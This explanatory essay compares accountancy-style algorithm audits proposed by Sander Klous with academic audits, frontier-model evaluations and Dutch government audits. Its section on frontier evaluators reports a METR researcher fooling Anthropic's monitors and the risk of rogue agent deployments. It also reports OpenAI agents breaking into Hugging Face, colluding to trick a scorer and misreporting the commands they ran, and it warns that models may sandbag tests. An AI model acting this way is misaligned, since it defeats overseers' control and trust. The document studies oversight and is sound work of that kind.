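# Sander Klous's case for auditing algorithms like company accounts, compared with other ways of checking AI

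## What does Sander Klous propose, and how would such an audit work?

Sander Klous, a Dutch physicist who became a partner at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, wants the algorithms that choose news stories, score borrowers or plan routes to be audited much as companies' annual accounts are. Accountants call this kind of check assurance. An independent expert checks whether something meets stated criteria and reports a conclusion, so that other people can rely on it. Algorithm assurance applies this to an algorithm, or to the way an organisation develops and uses one. Organisations would be responsible for their own algorithms, and auditors would report on whether the organisations have them under control.

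Klous took his doctorate in high-energy physics in 2005 and worked on projects at CERN, including the ATLAS experiment that helped to find the Higgs boson. From 2014 he held an unpaid, sponsored chair in big data at the University of Amsterdam. His entry in the university's register of professors, *prof. dr. S. Klous, 1973*, lists him as full professor of AI for Auditing since May 2024, and KPMG's *The power of human work* lists him as a partner for data and AI. His research now includes AI as a tool for auditors, which is a different subject from auditing AI. *Een langzaam ontluikende liefde* (Wielaard, 2025) describes a five-year university programme in which he leads the work on non-financial risks. His popular books are *We Are Big Data*, runner-up for Dutch management book of the year in 2015, and *Trust in a Smart Society* (2017). His co-author, Nart Wielaard, writes about business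 and accountancy.

The proposal is modelled on financial auditing. A company's directors draw up its accounts and may have reasons to make the figures look better than they are. Shareholders and banks cannot inspect the books, so an outside auditor gathers evidence and publishes a short opinion on whether the accounts are free of errors big enough to mislead readers. Auditors cannot check every invoice in a large company, so they start with its controls. These are procedures or technical measures that prevent or detect errors, such as a rule that one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Where the controls work, auditors can test fewer payments directly. Their opinion offers a high degree of confidence but no guarantee.

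### The 2017 paper for the tax authority

Klous (2017) applied this model to data analysis in a short Dutch paper addressed to the tax authority, *Data-analyse binnen een maatschappelijke normenkader* ("Data analysis within a framework of social norms"), which he signed both as a KPMG partner and as a professor. He warned that much could go wrong when tax authorities use data to estimate risks and predict behaviour. Organisations should first have colleagues review each other's analyses and keep records that let someone trace a result back to its data. He thought this would not be enough, and called for government oversight of five themes: cyber security, IT controls (who may change a system, for instance), data governance, software quality and ethics.

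Klous wrote that every recent incident with data analysis came down to one or more of the five themes. He listed no incidents, and because ethics is one of the themes, it is hard to think of one that would fall outside them. More usefully, he observed that standards already existed for most of what the themes cover, but that work and public debate were still needed on how to explain advanced algorithms and how to test them against a society's values.

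Klous pointed to the Dutch rule on data breaches, then a year old, as a model for oversight. It required organisations to report their own breaches, which the regulator would previously have had to find. Klous saw two advantages in this approach. It spreads work that no central body could do alone over thousands of organisations, each with a modest task, and it places the costs on those who profit from the data.

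Klous acknowledged the weakness of self-reporting in an interview the same year, in Compact's *Mind the gap*, where he said the number of reports showed that organisations were underreporting. He proposed what he called the accountancy model, in which authorities would require independent organisations to certify the reports. The regulator could stay small while the checking grew with the number of algorithms, and authorities could add new requirements one at a time.

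The scaling argument is sound but limited, because auditing changes who does the work without reducing the total amount. Someone must still train enough auditors and oversee them. Klous conceded much of this in his 2017 paper, where he wrote that auditors must invest heavily, cooperate closely with regulators and be ready to account for themselves in public. He also wrote that society and the accountants had the most to gain. In this version of his proposal, private auditors work within a system of public oversight that requires organisations to submit to audits.

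### The 2018 model, step by step

Klous gave a fuller account a year later, written with Frank van Praat, a KPMG colleague who was then leading the development of the firm's AI assurance services. *In algorithms we trust* (Van Praat and Klous, 2018) explains that the audit profession grew out of public distrust of companies' annual reports more than a century ago. Van Praat and Klous see a similar unease about algorithms and propose a similar answer. The motive is comparable, but the parallel is weaker for the method, because financial auditors today measure accounts against detailed accounting rules, and Van Praat and Klous admit that the norms for algorithms are "far from crystal clear".

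The next element is materiality, the threshold above which an error matters to the people relying on what is audited. In company accounts, it depends on factors such as the company's revenue and place in society, and it determines how much testing the auditor does. For algorithms, van Praat and Klous would set it by impact, so an algorithm that advises on prison sentences deserves far more scrutiny than one that recommends films. The number of people affected also matters, since an error in a Facebook feed may be minor if it misinforms one reader but is serious if it misinforms hundreds of millions. In his lecture slides *Trusted Analytics*, Klous also considers complexity, and determines an algorithm's level of risk from its place on a grid of impact against complexity.

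Financial auditors use materiality to decide which errors are too big, but Van Praat and Klous use it mainly to decide which algorithms need the most attention. That is a sensible way to plan an audit, but it does not establish how many wrong sentencing recommendations are too many. They ask when an algorithm is good enough, and expect the courts to decide case by case.

The third element is the three lines of defence, a division of labour that most large organisations already use for financial risk. For algorithms, the first line consists of the data analysts and programmers who build and run them and manage the risks of that work. The second consists of experts in fields such as security, privacy and ethics, who oversee and advise the first line, as risk and compliance specialists do for financial risk. The third consists of auditors, who check both and form an opinion from the controls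 that the other two lines have set up. External auditors build on the same structure, and some versions of the model count them in the third line.

Van Praat and Klous locate the difficulty between the first line, the programmers, and the second, the risk specialists. Programmers organise their work around architecture, testing and data management, while risk specialists think in domains like privacy. Someone has to translate a privacy officer's requirement into a programmer's daily tasks. If the organisation only adds forms and sign-offs, it creates bureaucracy that can't keep up with software teams. Van Praat and Klous want controls built into the ordinary work of making software, with one control serving several requirements at once, as banks have learned to do with overlapping regulations. They describe this goal more than the method for reaching it, but they are probably right about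 where such schemes fail, because an auditor who relies on controls depends on the quality of those controls.

The audit ends with an "integrated opinion" on how an organisation develops and deploys its algorithms, which the organisation can use to show the public that it governs them properly. In the 2017 version the state required the check, whereas here an organisation obtains the opinion mostly to earn trust.

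### Do the auditors look under the hood?

The second, more important change between the two texts is in what the auditors would assess. In 2017 Klous gave the independent checkers two jobs: to watch over access to data and the processes around it, and to determine whether the analyses stay within society's norms and values. He wanted such checkers because citizens cannot see for themselves whether things are in order under the hood, where the analysis happens. In 2018 he and van Praat wrote that auditors would assess whether the organisation had taken its responsibility, not what takes place under the hood. They argued that people can see why a house needs a circuit breaker without understanding the circuits in a household appliance.

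The two positions might be reconciled if auditors compared an algorithm's results with a norm, which is possible without knowing how it reached them. But the 2018 article describes an audit of controls, which checks whether controls exist and work and does not test the algorithm's outputs directly. The comparison with a circuit breaker also makes the argument look stronger than it is. A breaker responds to one measurable quantity at a limit that engineers have agreed on, while peer review, a typical control over algorithms, catches only what the reviewers can recognise as wrong.

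*WHAT/IF* (2020), an exploratory paper from the Dutch accountants' professional body, NBA, to which both van Praat and Wielaard contributed, concluded that the conventional approach was inadequate for systems that learn from data. The auditor must also assess the training data, the choice of algorithm and the developers' methods for testing it. Another KPMG team, Özer, van der Krogt and den Bieman (2022), went further in *Zonder gedegen validatie van algoritme geen publiek vertrouwen meer* ("No more public trust without thorough validation of algorithms"). They described going through a model's code in detail, running it again, and repeating the run with slightly altered inputs to see whether the results remain stable. Their validator reports to the organisation, so this is a service to management rather than an opinion for outsiders.

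KPMG now advertises audits that go beyond a process-oriented test and give insight "under the hood". According to its page on AI assurance, it can give an opinion at the level of either the organisation or the individual system. The auditors first agree with the client what needs assurance, such as a system's performance or its possible bias. They then choose the criteria and tests, and finally carry out the audit and report their findings.

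A fictional lender shows what the tests could look like. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a September 2025 article in KPMG's own journal, follows an app that scores loan applicants, and pairs a check of the surrounding controls with a more direct test for each criterion:

| Criterion | Check of controls or documents | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the lender have fairness policies, and did developers record steps against bias? | Compare approval rates between groups, such as men and women |
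| Reliability | Does the lender keep up-to-date logs of error rates and of drift in performance? | Feed in old applications again and see whether the scores match |
| Security | Do access limits and encryption work? | Inspect five to ten data operations for correct encryption and masking |

The fairness row contains an outcome test, which directly tests what a system does. If the app approved 60% of men and 48% of women (invented figures), the test would show a gap of 12 percentage points that no review of policy documents would have revealed. The reliability test is weaker than it looks, because a biased model gives the same biased score twice. Matching scores show that the system is stable but don't show whether it is right. The article suggests adding manual calculations for a sample of cases, which suits fixed rules and thresholds better than a score that the system has learned.

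The audit looks inside the algorithm only to a limited extent. Most of these tests observe behaviour from outside, and the article's code review is a high-level check of whether programmers followed their house rules. The clear change since 2018 is that KPMG's method now includes outcome tests as well as the audit of controls. There is continuity in the people involved, as Compact's author page, *Frank van Praat MA MSc RE*, lists the 2025 article among van Praat's contributions. The lender is fictional and the web pages are advertising, so they show what KPMG offers but not what its auditors have found.

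The 2025 article also ranks evidence by the level of assurance it supports. It ties direct testing to "reasonable assurance", the level behind an opinion on annual accounts, and reviews of controls or documents to "limited assurance", which normally amounts to a statement that nothing wrong came to the auditor's attention. By that rule, the 2018 audit could support only limited assurance about an algorithm. Auditors do routinely give reasonable assurance about controls themselves, but that is a narrower claim. The article also requires auditors to make judgements about norms again, because it tells them to tailor the criteria to each system and use professional judgement. Someone who decides whether 12 points is an acceptable gap is applying a social norm. Klous seems to have seen this danger early. Accountant (2019), the Dutch profession's magazine, reported that he supported a role for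 accountants on certain conditions, including an agreed framework to test against.

### The arithmetic of audit risk

Auditors have a formula for deciding how much direct testing they need, and Wielaard has suggested that it could serve for algorithms:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves something that contains a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises if nobody does anything to prevent it. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's controls fail to stop or catch it. The Dutch auditing standard on risk assessment (NBA, 2021) treats inherent and control risk as the components of the risk that the accounts are wrong before the audit. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests also miss the error. Of inherent, control and detection risk, the auditor can set only detection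 risk, by testing more or less.

Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. The auditor cautiously sets inherent risk at 100% and, after examining the controls, sets control risk at 40%. Detection risk may then be at most 0.05 / (1.00 × 0.40) = 0.125, or 12.5%. If the auditor doesn't rely on the controls at all, control risk is 100% and detection risk may be at most 5%, which requires more testing.

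The result depends on the 40% estimate. If the true figure is 80%, the same tests leave an audit risk of 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.125 = 10%, twice what the auditor meant to accept, and the audit file would not show it. For a payment system, the auditor has evidence for the estimate, because the same control operates thousands of times a year and a failure usually leaves a trace, such as a payment without an invoice. A learning system provides much less evidence. Developers retrain it, so a control that worked on the spring version may not work on the autumn one. NBA compares AI with an extremely fast form of change management. Many errors also stay hidden. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. A single flaw can also defeat several controls at once. If the historical data are skewed, the developers' test set and the reviewer's benchmark may be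 skewed in the same direction.

Better records would help with some of this. In his inaugural lecture, *From scientific results to business impact*, Klous (2026) looks ahead to small software agents and traceable workflows that keep automated systems accountable. An auditor could then see which version took which step, but not what happened to the rejected applicants. When auditors can still only guess at control risk, it is prudent to assume it is high and test outcomes. KPMG's method has moved in that direction.

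### A navigation app under audit

Klous's favourite example is a navigation system. In an interview with Nikhef (2016), the Dutch institute for particle physics, he asked how you know that it takes you the fastest way and does not steer you past the petrol station that sponsors the map. Van Praat and Klous turned the question into three requirements: the map data must be valid, the route calculation must work reliably in varying circumstances, and the result must serve the user. The details of the example below are invented, except for one incident.

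The auditor first needs criteria. "Serves the user" is too vague to test, so the company and the auditor agree on a rule that no sponsor may lengthen a route unless the driver has asked for a stop. The audit then needs thresholds for materiality, meaning which errors are serious enough to count, with a much stricter threshold for danger than for detours. Losing a minute matters little to a tourist, but an error that puts people in danger is material even if it is very rare. NBA recounts that in August 2018 police in Amsterdam stopped a group of American tourists whose app had sent them by bicycle through a road tunnel where cars drive at about 100 km/h.

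Inside the company, the programmers check map updates and review each other's changes. The compliance officer has written a policy that advertising must not influence routes. On its own, that is the sort of second-line document that never reaches the first line, the programmers. The company connects the policy to their work with an automatic test. Before each release, the software plans the same thousand trips with and without the sponsors' data, and blocks the release if any route differs. The auditor then works through the stages named in Klous's slides, checking whether the control is well designed, whether it exists in the release process, and whether it worked throughout the year, including when the sales department was in a hurry.

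The 2018 audit would stop about there, and it would miss at least one kind of failure. If the app learns its preferences from past trips, and an older version sent drivers past the sponsor, those routes are now in the training data. Removing the sponsors' data from the release test then changes no routes, so the control passes even though the app still favors the sponsor.

An outcome test could catch sponsored detours. The auditor draws trips at random and compares each with the best route on an independent map. Suppose 2% of trips contain a sponsored detour and the auditor always recognises one. An auditor who relies partly on the controls needs 103 trips to push the chance of seeing no detours below 12.5%. One who gives the controls no credit needs 149 trips to push it below 5%. Relying on the controls saves only 46 trips, which hardly justifies the work of assessing them. For a dangerous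 error on one trip in a thousand, the numbers are 2,079 and 2,995, and assessing the controls starts to be worthwhile. Navigation is an easy case because a second map supplies the right answer. Prison sentences and loan refusals have no comparable reference, so the auditor has to rely more on controls in the cases where control risk is hardest to estimate.

The auditor's final opinion depends on which version of the audit model they follow. Under the 2018 version, it covers whether the company properly governs the development and use of its routing algorithm. Under the 2025 version, it would list the criteria, the tests and the period, and disclose anything the auditor could not see. It would cover the app as it was during that period, but the company may release a new version the following week.

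## What do academic audits and independent model tests find that an audit of controls can miss?

In the navigation example, the company and the auditor agree on the criteria before testing begins. Academic researchers don't need the company's agreement, so they can choose a standard it never considered. In a well-known study of American health care, doing so exposed a bias that the developer's own measure of success had hidden.

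### A health-care algorithm that worked as designed

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. The study's patient records date from 2013 to 2015 and the product has presumably changed since, but the paper's explanation of how the bias arose is still relevant.

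The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to produce a risk score for the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider it for patients above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records, including diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results. If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those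 selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors, among other reasons. Accurate predictions of Black patients' costs therefore understated how ill they were.

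An audit of the developer's controls could have found them all working and still missed the flaw. The developer's actual controls are unknown, but peer reviewers would have found the predictions accurate for the chosen target, and a privacy officer would have confirmed that the algorithm ignored race. Outside benchmarking did not reveal the flaw either. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. The hospital also had human review, which helped slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

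An auditor who tested outcomes by comparing predicted with actual costs for each race would also have passed the algorithm. The researchers found the problem by measuring health instead. An auditor with the same records could have done this too, but would have had to reject the client's definition of success, which is a lot to expect of someone who agrees on the criteria with the client beforehand.

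Retraining the model also suggests that the choice of target caused the disparity. The researchers trained new versions on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was costs and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. The group chosen by health accounted for 12.1% of all costs rather than 16.5%, a drawback for a programme meant partly to save money. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, such a change was planned for the product but not yet made.

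The researchers could not learn from their data why the developers had chosen to predict costs, whether a colleague had objected, or whether the company had any procedure for reviewing such a choice. An auditor inside the company could have asked. The researchers also depended on luck, because they reached the algorithm through a hospital that held its inputs, its scores and records of the patients' later health. They took no money from the manufacturer and signed no confidentiality agreement, so they were more independent than any hired auditor, but the manufacturer could also have ignored them.

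### How much access is enough?

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, want such access to depend less on luck. They compare audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and conclude that audits alone will not make companies accountable. Someone must also design institutions to settle who chooses the targets, vets the auditors, gives them access and acts on their findings. The paper proposes a national incident reporting system to direct auditors to the algorithms most worth examining, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and help secure protected access. Klous's 2017 paper also proposed public oversight of private auditors. The main difference is who chooses the auditor, because Raji and colleagues want room for outsiders who have no contract with the company.

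In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only put questions to a system and look at the answers. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, such as the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to see which abilities its safeguards hide. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the data, documents and internal test results behind the system. The health-care case supports this last demand. A tester who submitted pairs of invented patients, identical except for race, would have found no difference, because race was not an input. To find the problem, the researchers had to know the training target and the patients' later health.

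*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the necessary minimum because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system, works on any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also treats the results as a guaranteed guide to how a system behaves in practice. That was always doubtful for learning systems, and it is harder to defend now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a proposal led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, warns that more capable models may deliberately do badly in tests. Companies also use some models only internally, where outsiders cannot query them.

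Developers rarely hand over a model's weights, and evaluators who run black-box tests through a developer's own service reveal their questions to the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method for testing a model without disclosing the weights or the questions. Thirty authors led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined published the method in August 2026. They tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, so it is a proof of concept. It removes one good excuse for refusing tests, but an evaluator who never sees the weights still cannot do the white-box work that Casper and colleagues consider necessary.

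### Who decides what counts as fair?

Better access does not supply the standard that van Praat and Klous admitted was missing. Some standards also conflict. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts the argument over COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica called it discriminatory because its error rates differed between racial groups. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for everyone. Both standards sound reasonable, but a tool can meet both only in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

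An invented example shows why. A tool labels people high or low risk, and in both of two groups 60% of those labelled high and 20% of those labelled low go on to reoffend. The label therefore means the same thing in each group. Now suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, but only 30 of 100 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Of these, do not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
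| All who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 60% | 14% |

An auditor with complete data could still write either a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Van Praat and Klous leave such questions to the courts. The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit has tried a quicker approach, which it calls "algoprudence" by analogy with jurisprudence. Its staff investigate a real case and write up the ethical questions that existing rules leave open. A panel of experts and representatives of those affected then discusses them, and the foundation publishes the panel's reasoned but non-binding advice for other organisations to use as a precedent.

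*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* ("Risk profiling for social welfare re-examination"; El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out a panel's advice on an algorithm that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to select welfare recipients for benefit reviews. Journalists had obtained the technical documents through freedom-of-information requests. The panel accepted profiling under strict conditions and assessed each variable. It advised that the city could use age, missed appointments and reminders to supply information, but should not use postcode, gender, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist or an official's impression of someone's assertiveness. The panel also rejected the city's training method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, because nobody could adequately explain its selections to the people selected.

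Unlike Klous's auditor, the panel hardly considered governance or data quality. El Aazani and colleagues found serious failings in these areas but thought existing frameworks already gave enough guidance on them. Klous had made a similar distinction in 2017 between what standards already covered and what society still had to decide. The two methods would fit together well, with a panel ruling on which variables are acceptable and an auditor checking that the city complies.

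The auditor of the loan app also needed to know how large a difference between groups is too large, which a list of permitted variables does not establish. Acceptable inputs can still produce a biased result, as happened with the health-care algorithm even though it excluded race. Another panel might also disagree about age, and no voter or court has given either panel authority. Still, published reasons are easier to challenge than professional judgement recorded in an audit file.

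### What evaluators of frontier models test

Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly test what a model could do and whether its safeguards would stop it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and tries to get around safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institute and its US counterpart have found safety problems in pre-release tests, which developers then fixed. METR, an American nonprofit, focuses on AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and on whether they could escape human control.

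In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it withstand serious efforts to shut it down.

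In one experiment, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Current models would find this much harder because they reason in writing, which monitors can read. Monitors that had also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost at once. An auditor who confirmed that the monitors existed and had run all year could have missed the weakness, because the evidence from an ordinary year may not include an attack by a clever opponent. Financial auditors do worry about fraud, but few would attempt it themselves to test a company's controls.

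In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Some 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In more than 7% of the records, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, though they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

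No review of policies would have produced these discoveries about behaviour. But the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the break-in went, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. Klous's auditor would start with questions close to these. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the study to events between 7 and 13 July, although Greenblatt notes that agents had used such message boards since May. Passages quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* say that the investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Some readers there argued that terms like these ruled out real independence. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the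 investigators back when their data proved insufficient.

### AVERI's ladder of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose combining such tests with a review of the whole company. Their auditors would examine models, computer security and how managers make safety decisions, then report one of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches current best practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, requires more confidential information and a broader view of the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and still need research.

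The proposal borrows heavily from financial auditing. Private experts would examine confidential material and publish a conclusion with a stated level of assurance. They would disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Klous's model has the same basic structure, but Brundage and colleagues depart from it in two useful ways. Auditors could define their own measures instead of checking only those the company prefers, and a conclusion would lapse when a key assumption behind it no longer held. The lapse rule would deal with the navigation app whose maker releases a new version a week after the audit.

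The ladder also ranks evidence differently from KPMG, which puts direct tests above reviews of controls. Brundage and colleagues put tests of a single system near the bottom, and say auditors gain confidence as they also examine the organisation around it. The two rankings serve different purposes. A direct test is better evidence that this lender's app treats men and women alike, but it offers little assurance about a model that the company has not shown to anyone. Like Klous, some of the group have an interest in their proposal's success, since they work for organisations that already test AI, including METR.

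The table compares what actually happened in three cases with the audit that van Praat and Klous described in 2018.

| | Van Praat and Klous's model | Obermeyer and colleagues | Algorithm Audit's panel | METR's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Controls over algorithms | Risk scores against patients' health | Variables and methods for profiling | Agents' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
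| Standard | Still to be settled, partly by courts | Equal illness at equal scores | The panel's own reasoned judgement | METR's definition of a rogue deployment |
| Access | Internal, by agreement | Data from a hospital that used the algorithm | Documents released after journalists' requests | Internal models and information, by agreement |
| Who pays | The audited organisation | A health-care foundation | Not commissioned by Rotterdam | Donors |
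| What they publish | An opinion on governance | Methods, results, code and synthetic data | Advice with reasons | Findings, after companies' redactions |

### Does independence from fees bring independence from the company?

METR isn't paid by companies for these assessments, so it avoids the conflict of interest of an auditor whose income depends on the client, but it still depends on the companies for access. In the early 2026 exercise, METR let each company redact its confidential information, and withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of that information. METR acknowledged that the need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise and some of its judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. However, the companies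 had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. METR's openness about these limits makes its report easier to trust, but readers cannot know what a less dependent evaluator would have published.

The access also depends on individual employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety before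 its near-term interests, and the researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to enforce its rules, since evaluators can't expect companies to share secrets if employees break the terms. But the researchers' fear that the dismissals would discourage open disagreement matters to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is right. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may tell METR less, and METR may never learn what it missed. On either account, OpenAI both set the rules for what its staff could share with an outside investigator and judged whether they had broken them.

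## What can public inspectors do that private auditors cannot?

METR could examine OpenAI only on terms that OpenAI accepted. Regulatory inspection doesn't need such an agreement, because it is done by a public authority that can demand information or impose penalties. Its advantage is clearest when an organisation refuses to cooperate. A private auditor whose client withholds data can decline to give an opinion or resign, but the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, can make the organisation hand the data over. Under EU data protection law, it can also order the organisation to stop using an algorithm, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

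Public inspectors don't depend on fees from the organisations they inspect, so they don't risk losing a client when they report bad news. But they depend on government funding, which is awkward when they inspect the government. Their powers also vary. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, can demand documents from ministries but cannot fine them or order them to switch off an algorithm. Its 2022 audit of nine algorithms is a good test of how much an inspector can achieve without penalties.

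### Nine government algorithms

The Court first needed criteria, but the government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The Court therefore compiled one in 2021 in consultation with government organisations. The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested", 2022), published under the Court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, explains that the list draws on existing laws and standards. The list covers governance, model and data, privacy, IT management and ethics, which is close to the five themes Klous proposed in 2017. It pairs each risk with a question. For example, former employees might still have access to an algorithm, so the auditors ask whether the organisation changes access rights when someone leaves.

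The Court then picked nine algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought most likely to be badly managed. As the Court points out, the results therefore don't show how common failures are across government. The Court asked each organisation to explain and document how it limited every risk, held interviews, and rated each control effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a control was ineffective, the remaining risk was rated high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important element.

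Three of the nine algorithms passed, all of them technically simple. They match traffic fines to addresses, alert municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments, and help decide whether someone is medically fit to drive. The systems for rent benefit, state pensions and Covid support failed mainly because of weak IT controls. The organisations could not show that only the right employees could see the data or change the algorithm. The other three, used by the police, the migration department and the agency for identity data, failed on several counts. The identity agency had outsourced a system that judges passport photos, under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. It did not know which features the system used, so it could not tell whether the system rejected some groups' photos more often.

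Like the auditor in van Praat and Klous's model, the Court audited controls. It found that most of the organisations did not check for bias and concluded that it could not rule bias out, but it did not run the missing tests itself. Those tests matter for the police system, which uses historical data to predict where and when crime is likely. If officers once watched certain neighbourhoods more closely, they recorded more crime there, and the system may now send them back. Finding out requires a test of the system's outcomes. Legal access makes such a test possible, but an authority still has to decide to run it.

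Unlike most hired auditors, the Court chose what to audit and sent the results to parliament with the names of those who had failed. The state secretary responsible for digital affairs then asked whether the six algorithms could safely stay in use. The departments' own information and privacy officers replied that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being. Some organisations disputed the findings. The Court called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying, but it could only suggest that the responsible minister tell them to act.

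The Court has audited AI every year since. In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, two of its auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, report that organisations have made great progress in documenting how they use personal data. They are judging the effect of their own work, and the police are a counterexample. In 2022 the police had made no privacy assessment for their crime-prediction system. In June 2026 the Court told parliament that the police had none for iTrechter, a system that applies profiles to data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. It added in its answers (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026) that the police could justify the characteristics in the profiles with objective information but had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts one group at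 a disadvantage.

### The student-finance case

Indirect discrimination was also the problem at DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) lists the three criteria that raised a student's score: vocational education, a short distance to the parents' home and a young age. The profile did not include origin.

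Journalists exposed the problem in June 2023. According to Algorithm Audit, lawyers had told them that 367 of the 376 students they represented against DUO had a migration background. Students who find a lawyer are not a random sample, but the figure was alarming enough for DUO to stop using the profile at once. The government's internal audit service was already examining the process because DUO had asked it to in 2022, the education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The service was asked to check whether DUO met the requirements for protecting personal data, which it could do without comparing how often DUO checked students of different origins.

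DUO then hired Algorithm Audit, the foundation whose panel judged Rotterdam's welfare algorithm. This time the foundation also did statistical work, looking for bias in the whole process and testing the criteria on random samples of students from 2014 and 2017. Random samples are needed because inspections guided by a profile can make the profile look accurate even when it isn't. Suppose that 5% of both vocational and university students misuse the grant (invented figures). If inspectors visit 900 vocational students and 100 university students, they will catch about 45 and 5, and vocational students will seem more likely to misuse it. A random sample would show that the two rates are equal. The government told the Tweede Kamer that, among DUO's students, the link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify the criterion. The samples were years old by then, but DUO had never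 evaluated its algorithm.

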